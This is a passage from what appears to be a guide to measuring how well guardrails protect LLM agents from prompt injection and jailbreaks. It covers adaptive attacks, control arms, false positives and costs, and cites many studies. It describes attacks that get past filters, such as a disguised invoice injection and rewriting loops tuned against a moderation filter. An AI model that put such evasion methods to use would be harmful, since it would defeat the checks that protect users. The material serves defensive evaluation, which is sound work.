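The email agent needs both kinds of protection. An exact check can stop the agent from sending out an access key but can't detect every summary of a confidential meeting.

### A fair comparison of the two agents

The tester should tune the attack separately against the guarded and the unguarded agent, with the same budget for each. An attack tuned only on the unguarded agent isn't adapted to the guardrail, so the measured gap between the agents is too large. Tuning only on the guarded agent tends to make the gap too small, because the attacker accepts a weaker attack in order to disguise it, and the unguarded agent doesn't require the disguise.

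*Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) shows that attacks can be more effective when they are chosen with the defence in mind. On Gemma 3, such attacks left a risk score of 0.87 after the defence had acted, compared with 0.57 for attacks chosen without regard to it. Using 16 test probes instead of four to choose the attacks raised each score by less than 0.04. How the attacks were chosen made little difference on Qwen 3.8, where the risk stayed below 0.05 in both cases.

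Ma and colleagues follow the rule in AutoDojo. Their program starts from known injections and spends six rounds on each target, rewriting the text according to how often it has worked. It repeats the whole process for each guarded agent and for the unguarded one. These are the results for an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, an older model, over 389 cases. The gaps are calculated from the ASRs:

| Defence | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, tuned attack | Gap, fixed | Gap, tuned |
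|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | – | – |
| PromptGuard | 54.2% | 49.4% | 4.4 points | 3.0 points |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 46.0 points | 19.0 points |
| Protect AI | 7.2% | 15.4% | 51.4 points | 37.0 points |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 58.6 points | 24.4 points |
| Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% | 50.4 points | 44.7 points |

PIGuard ranks first of the five against the fixed attack but only third against tuned ones. In one example, a user asks the agent to pay a bill that the attacker has edited. The fixed attack inserts a blunt command, which PIGuard deletes. The tuned version looks like an ordinary invoice with the attacker's account number on it. It contains no explicit command, so PIGuard lets it through and the agent pays.

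Tuning lowered the ASR of the unguarded agent from 58.6% to 52.4% because Ma and colleagues, to isolate what tuning adds, make the program return a newly written injection even when an old one works better. A real attacker would use whichever works better, so an evaluator who wants to know what an attacker can achieve should take the better of the fixed and tuned attacks for each target. For PIGuard, the guarded ASR stays at 28.0%, since the fixed attack never worked, and the unguarded ASR rises to at least 58.6%. The gap is then at least 30.6 points instead of 24.4.

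*AgentSecBench* (2026) takes the opposite view and gives every defence the same fixed attack, on the grounds that a comparison means nothing if one defence faces a stronger attack than another. The worry is reasonable, but identical text doesn't make an equal test when one guard's developers trained on that text and another's didn't. Equal budgets hold the attacker's effort constant instead. The tester can also report both results, as follows:

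1. Fix the goals, the attacker's access and the attack program, and use them for both agents.
2. Start the search afresh against each agent, with the same number of full runs per goal. Count blocked attempts as runs.
3. For each goal, record whether any attack worked, including those on the fixed list.
4. Run the attacks found against each agent on the other one, unchanged, and report those results separately.

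The fourth step simulates an attacker who developed the attack without the guardrail in place. How well an attack transfers depends on whether it was developed against a more or less resistant target. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the later contest mentioned above, in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked on the others 44–81% of the time, but those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. If guardrails behave like resistant models, testing with attacks developed on the unguarded agent will make the guardrail look much better than testing with attacks developed against the guardrail.

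Equal budgets can still favour one attack method over another. Ma and colleagues found that PISmith, which uses reinforcement learning, did much better with the training budget its designers recommend than with AutoDojo's smaller budget. A small budget therefore favours attacks that work well early, and testers should try more than one budget where possible.

Results from different tests can't replace this comparison. Without external filters on Gemini 3.6 Flash, a swarm run by GLM-5.3 succeeded in about 89% of Kurakin and colleagues' scenarios. With Google's filters on, a similar attack using GLM-5.3 succeeded in only 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The filters may not explain the difference, because the second test also had different goals and allowed 25 tries instead of 150.

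### Casual attackers and determined ones

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power, to find out whether a defence can be broken, not how hard it is to break. A developer might object that this misses much of a guardrail's value. Most people who misuse a product won't run an 800-step search, and the attackers in Cisco Talos's logs mostly lied about having permission. If a guardrail stops nearly all such attackers, an ASR of 94% against a determined one is a poor measure of its everyday usefulness. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, saying that detectors are still worth having against unsophisticated attacks.

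Plotting attack success against the attacker's budget satisfies both sides. For each agent, the tester plots the share of goals achieved after one try, ten tries, a hundred and so on. The vertical distance between the curves is the robustness gap at that budget. A guardrail may lower the curve permanently or only shift it to the right, so that the attacker achieves as many goals but needs more tries. PromptGuard on Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly shifted the curve, as the median number of tries rose from 13 to 21 while the final attack success rate hardly changed.

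The curve also shows whether the test stopped too early. Against PIGuard, Ma and colleagues' attack succeeded 26.0% of the time with two rounds of tuning and 30.8% with twelve, so a longer search might not have changed the result much. The swarm's success rate against Gemini 4 Argon rose from 13% at 150 tries to 34% at 320 and was probably still rising. Deep and colleagues found that failures could come suddenly after a long quiet period. None of the defences had failed completely after 25 rounds, and a tester who stopped there would have missed the complete failures between rounds 39 and 277.

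Which part of the curve matters depends on whether the attacker can practise. An attacker who has to send a real email for every attempt may get only a few tries before the victim notices. But if the same agent is on sale to the public, the attacker can buy a copy, tune the attack in private until it works, and then send the victim a single email.

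## Setting up the guarded and unguarded agents

The guarded and unguarded agents should be identical except for the guardrail, so that any difference in attack success rate (ASR) comes from the guardrail. In practice, other things often differ too, and a guardrail can affect the agent's later steps as well as the step it checks.

### What to hold fixed

| Keep the same | What can go wrong otherwise |
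|---|---|
| Model version | The provider updates the model between the two runs, and the guardrail gets the credit |
| System prompt | Installing the guardrail adds a safety reminder to the prompt, which lowers the ASR without any filtering |
| Tools and permissions | One agent lacks the tool that the attack needs |
| Tasks and starting data | Emails sent in one run are still in the mailbox for the next |
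| Sampling settings and step limit | One agent runs out of steps before it reaches the attack |
| Judge | A stricter judge scores one of the agents |

It helps to alternate between the two agents during the test, because any change in the provider's service then affects both.

A tester who can't keep conditions the same should drop the comparison. *SafeMCP* (2026), a study of guardrails for agents, left Claude 3.5 Sonnet out of its AgentHarm tests because the study's software for connecting to the model clashed with the benchmark's. Patches made the two work together, but the baseline scores then differed substantially from the original benchmark's.

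The two agents differ only in the guardrail, including its threshold, its position and what happens after a block. To compare guards under the same conditions, *SafeMCP* had each one check every step and removed the hints that one of them, RL-Guard, normally sends back to the agent. These changes make the comparison of detection fairer, but a developer who plans to use RL-Guard with its hints would need to test it with them.

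### Four arms and two controls

Testing a guardrail with an input check and an output check requires four versions of the agent, or arms: no guardrail, input check only, output check only, and both. Without the single-check arms, the tester can't tell which check caused a change in the results. Many agents also have a check on tool calls, and three checks that can each be on or off make eight arms.

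Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-Guard*, ran all eight arms for a guardrail with three layers. Local checks look for injections and unintended tool calls inside each agent. Fixed rules limit which agents may exchange messages and in what format, and a language model checks the content of those messages. These are six of the eight results, averaged over six benchmarks, with GPT-5.6-Terra as the agent's model:

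| Layers switched on | ASR |
|---|---|
| None | 27.1% |
| Fixed rules | 26.4% |
| Message check | 21.7% |
| Local checks | 7.8% |
| Local checks and message check | 5.1% |
| All three | 4.8% |

The message check lowered the ASR by 5.4 percentage points on its own, but by only 2.7 points when the local checks were already running. The layers evidently stop some of the same attacks, so if a study adds them one at a time, the first layer added gets the credit for attacks that both would stop.

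The average also depends on the mix of attacks. About a third of the cases come from OverThink, a benchmark whose attacks are designed only to make the model do unnecessary reasoning. The full guardrail stopped all of these. When they are excluded, the guardrail lowers the ASR from about 23% to 7.5%, which is still a large improvement but smaller than the overall average shows.

If a guardrail enforces a written policy, it is also useful to test an agent that has the policy in its prompt but no enforcement. *AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with GPT-5.4-mini on 100 malicious tasks. The attack success rate was 22% with no defence, 17% with the policy in the prompt and 4% with the full guardrail, so most of the benefit came from enforcement.

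Testers should also record whether the guardrail or the model refused a request, because a log that records only the refusal would not show differences between the two. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) scored input filters and the model behind them as one system. The filters sharply lowered the score for refusal quality because a standard message replaced the model's own, more helpful reply.

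Two further arms serve as controls. One uses a simple rule-based filter, such as a keyword list, because a trained guard that can't beat a keyword list isn't worth using. In *LatentRiskBench* (2026), a benchmark of business agents, a keyword filter beat Llama Guard 3 on both overall risk scores (0.42 against 0.60, and 0.78 against 0.85; lower is better). A set of rules about single steps did better still, scoring 0.10 and 0.59. Llama Guard looks for harmful content, so it is poorly suited to spotting breaches of a company's procedures, as the comparison with the rules shows.

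The other control blocks at random, at the same rate as the guardrail. If it blocks a share *b* of attacks, then on average:

guarded ASR = (1 − *b*) × unguarded ASR

A guardrail that does no better than random blocking at the same rate is not picking out the attacks that would have worked. In the survey of jailbreak guardrails by Wang, Ji and colleagues, Llama Guard's input check left the attack success rate six points higher than random blocking would have.

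The random filter should also run on the harmless tasks, where a good guardrail blocks far less than the random filter does. If the guardrail checks individual tool calls, the random filter should too, because the chance of interrupting a task grows with the number of calls. The guard in *StepGuard* checked an average of 4.22 calls per AgentDojo task. A filter that blocked 5% of calls at random would interrupt about 19% of tasks of that length, and about 60% of tasks with 18 calls.

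### Jailbreaks against the model and against the pipeline

In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested jailbreaks on a model alone and on a pipeline that filters both the prompt and the answer. They merged five public prompt sets, removed near-duplicates and kept 417 harmful requests. Each has a harmless counterpart on the same topic. For example, a request for bomb-making instructions is paired with a request for a tutorial on the history of bomb technology.

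The evaluation used eight or nine published attacks against each of seven models, including Llama 2, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o. The six filters tested were OpenAI's moderation service, Llama Guard, PromptGuard, InjecGuard, GradSafe and OpenAI's reasoning model o3. All but GradSafe checked answers as well as prompts.

By their definition, an attack beats the pipeline if the prompt passes the input check, the answer passes the output check, and a judge (GPT-4) finds the answer harmful. That is the right definition, but the main results use a different measure, the pass rate. This is the share of attacks that neither check flags, whether or not the attack worked. The difference matters a great deal for a model that refuses most attacks. These are the results for OpenAI's filter against TAP, an attack in which a language model keeps rewriting the prompt:

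| | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| ASR without a filter | 31% | 98% |
| Prompts flagged | 60% | 71% |
| Answers flagged | 4% | 34% |
| Pass rate | 39% | 28% |

If the pass rate were read as a guarded ASR, it would mean that the filter made Llama 2 easier to attack. Xin and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks that succeed on Llama models are stealthier. That may be true, but many of Llama 2's answers were probably refusals. An output filter should not flag refusals, so the pass rate counts those failed attacks as having got through.

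A separate breakdown for Mistral 7B allows a proper comparison, because it records whether the input check flagged each prompt and whether the attack worked. ReNeLLM is an attack that rewrites a request and hides it inside another scenario. The last column is calculated with the formula for random blocking:

| Attack and input filter | ASR without filter | Prompts flagged | Guarded ASR | Guarded ASR with random blocking |
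|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP, OpenAI | 98% | 70% | 28% | 29% |
| TAP, Llama Guard | 98% | 87% | 12% | 13% |
| ReNeLLM, OpenAI | 85% | 34% | 53% | 56% |
| ReNeLLM, Llama Guard | 85% | 85% | 10% | 13% |

The filters barely beat random blocking here because nearly all the attacks work on Mistral, so it hardly matters which ones a filter stops. The harmless counterparts show the filters' skill. OpenAI's filter flagged 5% of them and Llama Guard 6%, whereas the random filters in the table would block between 34% and 87%. (The breakdown also covers an attack called DrAttack, but its figures contradict the study's main table. OpenAI's filter flagged 32% of the prompts according to one and 70% according to the other.)

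Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack they tested. One of the filters they credit, PromptGuard, is weak evidence for this because it also flagged 100% of the harmless requests. The other filter they single out, o3, is better evidence because it flagged 14% of the harmless requests.

PromptGuard's result may come from the way the experiment was set up. In *GuardrailAgent*, Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested what appears to be the same 2024 model and found that it flagged only 0.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts, compared with 100% in Xin and colleagues' test. PromptGuard labels each prompt as benign, injection or jailbreak, and Xin and colleagues may have counted "injection" as a detection while Chang and colleagues didn't. That could explain the gap, because a model trained to find instructions in documents can mistake any direct instruction from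 a user for an injection. The two tests also used different harmless prompts, but that alone seems unlikely to explain such a large difference. Testers should therefore report which labels lead to a block.

In a smaller experiment, Xin and colleagues adapted TAP to OpenAI's filter by counting an attempt as successful only if the answer also passed the filter. The ASR with the filter rose from 28.4% to 88.3%. The ASR for the model alone was 97.6%, so the robustness gap shrank from 69 points to 9. The adapted attack took 3.4 rounds on average instead of 2.0. Xin and colleagues say that filters meaningfully increase the effort needed for jailbreaking, but one or two more rounds of automatic rewriting is little extra effort.

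### Traps

A company that provides a model through its own interface may also run its own filters. The "unguarded" agent is then partly guarded, so the measured gap between it and the guarded agent is usually smaller than it would be without those filters. In Xin and colleagues' tests, one attack succeeded on 97% of goals with GPT-4 Turbo and on none with GPT-4o. Better training or a filter on OpenAI's side could explain the difference, and the results can't show which.

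A tester should ask the company which filters are running and log any block codes the interface returns. Repeating part of the test with an open model on the tester's own hardware also helps. If the company's filters can't be switched off, the result is still useful, but it measures what the guardrail adds to an already filtered service.

Another mistake is tuning the guardrail on the test data, which can happen through its settings as well as through training. For guards with a middle label between safe and unsafe, *StepGuard* tried counting that label as safe and as unsafe on its recorded benchmarks, and reported the better result. This favoured StepGuard's rivals, but the setting was still chosen using the test results.

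The StepGuard team also checked for overlap between its training and test data. Nearly all the test instructions clearly differed from the training instructions, but the tool descriptions overlapped more. When the team retrained the guard without the 186 examples whose tools most resembled those in the benchmarks, average accuracy stayed about the same (80.9%, compared with 79.2% before), so memorising tools probably doesn't explain the guard's scores.

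Kachuee and colleagues kept their development and test cases apart, but an AI coding agent wrote MAS-Guard's policies after seeing each benchmark's documentation and some sample cases. A developer might reasonably write equally detailed policies for a product, but the results are weaker evidence of how well MAS-Guard would work for a product whose policies are less detailed.

Agents may also try again after a block. In *StepGuard*, a blocked tool call returns a message, and the agent revises its plan. This can help the agent complete a legitimate task, but it can also give the attack another way to succeed. The tester should therefore score the final outcome instead of counting blocks, and give both agents the same step limit. The control filters should return the same message as the guardrail, or the comparison will partly measure the effect of the message's wording.

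Careless scoring can count an agent's crash as a success for the guardrail, as it could have with the GPT-5.1 agent whose tool calls never ran. The guard model can also be unavailable or give an unreadable verdict, and the software then has to allow the action or block it. *AgentTrust* (2026) argues that guardrails should fail safe when their model is unavailable. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) set DRIFT, a rival defence, to allow the action when a verdict was unreadable, on the grounds that blocking would stop far too many legitimate actions.

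When a guard returns no usable verdict, allowing or blocking by default could suit a product, but in a test either default makes the results reflect both the guard's judgement and its reliability. It is better to count unreadable verdicts separately and rerun any case interrupted by a technical fault. If some cases still cannot be completed, the tester can calculate the attack success rate (ASR) twice, counting them first as successful attacks and then as failed ones.

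When checks run in sequence, the later ones see only what the earlier ones let through. Chang and colleagues met this problem when they tested GuardrailAgent, which compares prompts and answers with a growing collection of known jailbreaks. Few attacks reached its output check, so they ran a separate test on jailbreaks that had produced unsafe answers from ChatGLM3-6B, a weakly protected model. Leaving out the failed attacks means that no output check gets credit or blame for a refusal. The last column is calculated from the others:

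| Defence | Missed by input check | Share of those caught by output check | Caught overall | Added by output check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 56.2% | 3.1% | 45.5% | 1.7 points |
| Llama Guard 4 | 40.8% | 13.7% | 64.8% | 5.6 points |
| GuardrailAgent | 13.7% | 15.9% | 88.5% | 2.2 points |
| AutoDefense | No input check | 47.3% of all answers | 47.3% | 47.3 points |

Chang and colleagues say that GuardrailAgent has the strongest output check of the three defences with two checks. The table can't show that, because each output check received a different set of jailbreaks. GuardrailAgent's output check received the 13.7% of jailbreaks that got past a fairly good input check. Llama Guard 4's received 40.8%, probably including many that were easier to spot. AutoDefense's received every answer, so its 47.3% isn't comparable with either.

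An output-only arm solves this problem by giving every output check the same answers to judge. For a chatbot, adding this arm requires no more attacks, because the tester can let the model answer every prompt, record what each check would have decided, and work out the results for all four arms from the log. An agent needs a separate run for each arm, because a block changes what the agent does next.

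### Agents that use tools

*AgentDojo* tests injections inside tasks that an agent can actually complete. Each simulated environment has a state, such as the contents of an inbox, a calendar and a set of files. A test case works as follows:

1. The benchmark picks a user task, such as paying a bill, and an attacker's goal, such as sending money to another account.
2. It places the injected text where an outsider could plausibly have written it. Because it stores a correct sequence of tool calls for each task, it can choose a place that the agent has to read.
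3. The agent works on the user's task with real tool calls, which change the state.
4. Ordinary code inspects the state afterwards. One function checks whether the agent completed the user's task, and another checks whether the attacker's goal was met.

The first version paired each of 97 user tasks with every attacker goal in the same environment, giving 629 cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* reports over 900 combinations.

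Debenedetti and colleagues used code rather than a language-model judge because a successful injection might hijack the judge as well. AgentDojo reports benign utility (the share of tasks completed with no attack present), the share of tasks completed correctly under attack, and the attack success rate (ASR). In the original tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, since weaker ones often tried to follow the injected instructions but failed to complete the attacker's task. A guardrail that makes an agent less capable can therefore lower the ASR without blocking any injections, so the tester needs all three figures.

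AgentDojo has become easy for defences. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) put one simple filter on what the agent sends to its tools and another on what the tools return. Together, the filters stopped every attack in AgentDojo and three other benchmarks. They attribute this result partly to weak attacks, and also found flawed success measures and software bugs in the benchmarks. A very low ASR on AgentDojo is therefore now the minimum a buyer should expect.

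*StepGuard* gives a good example of a controlled comparison on AgentDojo. Its guard, a small model, checks each tool call before it runs. The same agent, built on Qwen3.6-35B, works through the same tasks with the same tools and settings, and only the guard changes. The study repeats the comparison on AgentDyn, which has longer and less predictable tasks, and on AgentHarm, where the user is the attacker:

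| Guard | AgentDojo: ASR | AgentDojo: utility | AgentDyn: ASR | AgentDyn: utility | AgentHarm: harm score | AgentHarm: harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 89.7% | 21.2% | 73.3% | 22.8 | 70.9% |
| StepGuard | 1.2% | 90.7% | 9.3% | 66.7% | 3.4 | 52.8% |
| TS-Guard | 6.2% | 92.8% | 13.8% | 70.0% | 5.4 | 58.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.3% | 93.0% | 15.7% | 70.0% | 14.0 | 67.3% |
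| ShieldAgent | 18.1% | 85.3% | 20.0% | 70.0% | 1.3 | 18.7% |

TS-Guard comes from *ToolSafe*, and Qwen3-4B is a small general-purpose model used as a guard. On AgentDojo, StepGuard prevents about 95% of the attacks that succeed against the unguarded agent and doesn't reduce utility. Utility rises by one point, which is about one task in 97, so the rise isn't evidence that the guard helps the agent.

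On AgentDyn the guards rank in the same order, but StepGuard's relative reduction falls to 56%, and it has the lowest utility of the four. The study's headline figure, a 77.3% cut in the mean ASR, is based on an average across the two benchmarks, so it is not the reduction on either one. The AgentDyn result may also be optimistic. *AgentDyn* (2026) describes its attacks as relatively weak against the latest models, because research on attacks lags behind work on defences.

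On AgentHarm, ShieldAgent moves from last to first, but the agent it guards completes only 18.7% of harmless tasks. A random control that stopped tasks until only 18.7% of the harmless ones went through would also have lowered the harm score, from 22.8 to about 6.0. ShieldAgent's score of 1.3 is lower still, so it has some ability to tell harmful tasks from harmless ones, but much of its apparent advantage comes from blocking nearly everything. If random stopping had prevented as many harmless tasks as StepGuard did, the harm score would have been about 17, compared with 3.4 for StepGuard.

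StepGuard's training data help explain its weaker result against malicious users. The team drew its training examples from a pool in which about 79% concerned various kinds of injection and only about 2% concerned malicious instructions or jailbreaks. When the team added 1,000 examples of openly harmful requests, the guard's F1 on recorded AgentHarm steps rose by 7.8 points.

The study also tested MetaSecAlign-70B, which had an ASR of 1.9% on AgentDojo and 9.0% on AgentDyn, slightly below StepGuard's 9.3%. MetaSecAlign is a separate model trained to resist injections, not a filter, so using it changes the agent's abilities as well as its defences. The defences may therefore explain little of its lower utility (55.0% on AgentDyn).

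### Sorting the attacks that still succeed

Two guardrails with the same ASR can fail for different reasons, which call for different repairs. Qin and colleagues went through the successful attacks on AgentTrap, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the add-ons and helper files that an agent uses. It has 91 attacks. AIRGuard checks whether the user's task or a trusted policy authorises each action. They compared it with MELON and with ARGUS, a defence that checks whether trustworthy evidence supports the agent's decisions. Each pair of numbers is for GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.3-codex:

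| Defence | Successful attacks | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| AIRGuard | 8 and 9 | It did not recognise the decisive action as risky (5 and 6) |
| ARGUS | 20 and 23 | It blocked part of the attack, but the rest went through (10 and 12), or it never stepped in (10 and 9) |
| MELON | 17 and 24 | The decisive action got past its check (12 and 17) |

AIRGuard and MELON mostly need to judge single actions more accurately. Better detection would help ARGUS less in the cases where it had already blocked something. In those cases, ARGUS needs a way to stop the whole task, or at least to monitor the agent more closely after a block.

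Other testers can sort their own results by asking these questions about each successful attack, in order:

1. Did the decisive action pass through the guardrail at all?
2. Did the guard return a readable verdict?
3. Was the verdict wrong?
4. If it was right, did the software enforce it?
5. If the software blocked the action, how did the agent get round the block?

The first "no" to question 1, 2 or 4, or "yes" to question 3, shows which part needs repair. If there are no such answers, the fault is in what happens after a block.

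Sorting can also expose problems with the experiment. With GPT-5.4-mini, 13.2% of the attacks succeeded against the undefended agent, but 22.0% succeeded with ARGUS and 18.7% with MELON. The defences may have changed the agent's behaviour in a way that helped the attacker. The arms also may not have been fully comparable, since Qin and colleagues reused some results from existing runs where they could.

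Individual cases support that suspicion. In one, the agent with ARGUS refused the task and made no tool calls, yet the log records the attack as a success. In another, a run with MELON was counted as safe although the agent never reached the dangerous file. Neither outcome is evidence of how well the defence works, and neither case would have been visible in the summary percentages.

### Judging recorded traces

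Running an agent hundreds of times takes time and money, so some evaluators test guards on written records of an agent's steps instead. In *TraceSafe*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of more than 1,000 such records. They started with normal runs and inserted a risk at one step, so they know where each record becomes unsafe. *TraceSafe* covers 12 kinds of risk, including injections, privacy leaks, invented facts and mismatched tool formats.

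Recorded traces let a tester compare guards on exactly the same text and check whether each one flags the right step. They also show that resistance to jailbreaks barely predicts how well a guard handles traces, since its correlation with guards' scores on *TraceSafe* was only 0.05.

Content filters do badly on these records. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) gave guards complete traces from TraceSafe and measured macro-F1, which averages performance on safe and unsafe traces. Llama Guard 3 scored 48.2 and Qwen3Guard scored 34.6. If safe and unsafe traces are equally common, guessing at random would score about 50, and always giving the same answer would score about 33.

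A recorded trace can't show what would have happened after a block. It continues as if the guard had done nothing, but a real agent might have given up, found a safe way to finish the task or tried the same attack through another tool. Because the trace is fixed, it also can't be used to test the guard against an attacker who adapts. And if the tester inserted the unsafe step, the agent in the product might never have taken it, so a guard that flags the step may get full credit for preventing something that the model's own training would have prevented.

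Recorded traces can therefore measure a guard's accuracy up to its first block, but not the robustness gap. In *StepGuard*, for example, ShieldAgent classified only 56.4% of recorded AgentHarm steps correctly, the lowest accuracy of the four guards that were also tested live. Yet it had the lowest harm score when the agent was running. ShieldAgent misjudges most safe actions, which lowers its accuracy on recorded steps but also stops a live agent from doing much, whether harmful or not.

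## Measuring what the guardrail costs

A filter that blocks every message has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero, so a robustness gap means little without a measure of how much the guardrail harms ordinary users.

Most products have four costs to measure:

- **False positive rate** = harmless inputs that the guardrail blocks ÷ all harmless inputs
- **Loss of benign utility** = share of legitimate tasks the unguarded agent completes − share the guarded agent completes, with no attack present
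- **Added delay** = extra time the user waits because of the guardrail
- **Computing cost** = extra computation, usually as a percentage of what the model itself uses

A guardrail's false positive rate doesn't determine how much utility the agent loses. The agent may find another way to finish after a wrongly blocked tool call, or one wrong block may ruin an hour of work.

The delay a guardrail adds depends on when the check runs. An output check that waits for the complete answer delays every user. The classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by checking the answer during generation, as does one version of Qwen3Guard. But the software can't take back text the user has already seen. In that paper's tests, an implementation error let attackers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. With agents, the tester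 should time whole tasks, because short delays at every tool call add up.

Computing costs vary enormously. The guardrails that Zizzo and colleagues compared needed anywhere from 91 megabytes of memory to 26 gigabytes. Developers can save money as OpenAI does, by letting a cheap check choose what an expensive one examines. Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *CT0*, gives a formula for the cost of this arrangement, relative to running the expensive check on everything:

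relative cost = share passed on + (cost of cheap check ÷ cost of expensive check)

In one of the systems that Cunningham and colleagues built at Anthropic, the first classifier uses about a third as much compute as the second and passes on about 10% of traffic. Together they therefore use about 43% as much compute as the second classifier alone. The first can flag harmless requests fairly freely because the second can still clear them, but an attack that the first misses never reaches the second.

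### When most blocks are mistakes

When attacks are rare, a guardrail with a false positive rate of only 1% can block more harmless requests than attacks. Suppose a product receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are attacks. A guardrail that catches 90% of attacks and blocks 1% of harmless requests would block 90 attacks and 999 harmless requests, so only about 8% of the requests it blocks would be attacks. To raise that share to half, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

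The share of blocks that are right is called precision, and it depends on how common attacks are:

precision = (recall × share of attacks) ÷ (recall × share of attacks + false positive rate × share of harmless requests)

Zizzo and colleagues tested IBM's Granite Guardian 3.0 on two prompt collections. In the first, 16% of the prompts were malicious, and the guard's precision was 90.5%. In the second, only 376 of 10,703 prompts were malicious, and precision fell to 39.8%, although the guard caught a slightly larger share of the malicious prompts (94.4%, up from 91.6%). Its false positive rate, calculated from these figures, rose from about 1.9% to 5.2%. Even at 1.9%, precision on the second collection would have been only about 65% because attacks were rarer.

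Precision on a test set is therefore a poor guide to precision in a product. An evaluator should measure recall and the false positive rate separately, then apply the formula with an estimate of how often the product is attacked.

A guardrail with low precision can still be worth having. In the invented example, it blocks about 11 harmless requests for every attack it blocks. If only 40% of the blocked attacks would have worked on the unguarded agent, it prevents 36 successful attacks and blocks about 28 harmless requests for each one. That would be worthwhile if each attack emptied a bank account and each false positive only made the user click "confirm", but not if the attacks only made the agent write something rude.

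### Threshold curves and matched comparisons

A guardrail with an adjustable threshold has a curve of possible results. To draw the curve, the tester runs the guardrail on the attacks and the harmless requests, saves the scores, and calculates how many attacks and how many harmless requests it would block at each threshold. For an agent, the tester has to repeat the runs at several thresholds.

Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, a security company, and CT0 is its design for a small model that handles security work. The model can judge a request in two ways. Its fast mode returns a score without writing anything, and its slow mode writes out a verdict. These are the results on 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless requests from WildJailbreak, a public collection:

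| Guard | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fast mode, threshold 0.3 | 88.9% | 6.7% |
| Fast mode, threshold 0.2 | 95.5% | 16.2% |
| Slow mode | 96.6% | 14.3% |

Lowering the fast mode's threshold to 0.2 removes most of the slow mode's advantage in detecting attacks, so comparing only the first and last rows exaggerates that advantage. The slow mode still does slightly better on both measures, though the difference in false positives is only four requests.

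A fair comparison of two guardrails matches their false positive rates before comparing ASRs, as Meta's researchers did for the PromptGuard models. Giving both guardrails the same threshold doesn't make the comparison fair. Mayoral-Vilches hid 165 injections in tool results and added 70 harmless controls. The fast mode scored nearly every injection above nearly every control (AUC 0.998), but caught only 21 injections at the preset threshold of 0.5. A larger model from the same company had a lower AUC (0.969) but caught 145 at the same threshold. Neither flagged any controls. Lowering the fast mode's threshold to 0.2 would have caught 88 injections, still with no false positives, but Mayoral-Vilches tried that value only after the main test.

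Matching two guardrails' refusal rates on one set of traffic also doesn't guarantee a match on other traffic. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated an older and a newer filter so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's traffic, the older filter refused 0.073% of queries and the newer one 0.038%. They also built a probe, a classifier that reads the main model's internal activations and needs very little compute. It was nearly as good as a much larger classifier at catching jailbreaks when both refused 0.1% of WildChat, but it flagged more harmless science questions. A company whose customers are chemists should therefore match guardrails on chemists' questions.

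The matched false positive rate should also be acceptable for the product, because the better guard can depend on the rate. If two guards' curves cross, one may be better at 0.1% and the other at 5%.

### What a guarded agent no longer does

Mayoral-Vilches also placed guards around a live agent in AgentDojo, with CT0's small model running the agent. It attempted 32 tasks involving banking, office work, Slack and travel, once without an attack and twice with a fixed injection. Mayoral-Vilches repeated all of this with no guard and with three different ones, for 384 runs in total. The guards inspected what the tools returned and any proposed action that would change something. The last two columns are calculated from the results:

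| Guard | Successful attacks (of 64) | Benign tasks completed (of 32) | Robustness gap | Loss of benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 23 | – | – |
| Fast mode | 4 | 13 | 19 points | 31 points |
| Slow mode | 2 | 22 | 22 points | 3 points |

The two guards allowed similar numbers of successful attacks, and the difference between four and two could easily be chance. But the fast guard kept the agent from completing ten of the 23 tasks it completed without a guard, while the slow guard kept it from completing one. The fast guard does better than chance, because a random filter that lost as many benign tasks would have left about nine successful attacks. Even so, there's little reason to choose it here unless the slow guard takes too long.

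The third guard was a fixed pattern rule. It stopped all 64 attacks, but the agent completed only 18 of the 64 tasks under attack, compared with 42 without a guard. The test used two fixed injections, so the rule may have stopped every attack only because it matched their wording.

An evaluation should measure task completion under attack separately, because an attacker may be content to stop the agent from working. Anyone who can email the agent could plant a phrase that triggers the guard. In the test with 165 injections, the larger model's guard stopped the run whenever it flagged a tool result. Unwanted tool requests fell from 11 to 3, but completed legitimate tasks fell from 154 to 17.

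Sometimes a guard reduces the number of tasks a model completes without providing any benefit. Qwen3.5-4B, the general model on which CT0 is built, made no unwanted tool requests in that test without a guard. Adding one cut its completed tasks from 165 to 144.

Switching to a better model may also help more than adding a guard. The company's largest model, with 800 billion parameters, completed 28 of the 32 benign AgentDojo tasks without a guard, and none of the 64 attacks succeeded. The comparison with the small model isn't exact, because the large one was allowed to reason at greater length. It also costs far more to run.

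### Two generations of Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published robustness and cost figures for its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters trained on examples that a language model generates from written rules. The filters target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Sharma and colleagues first paid people to attack a prototype. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions. Nobody found one, but the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

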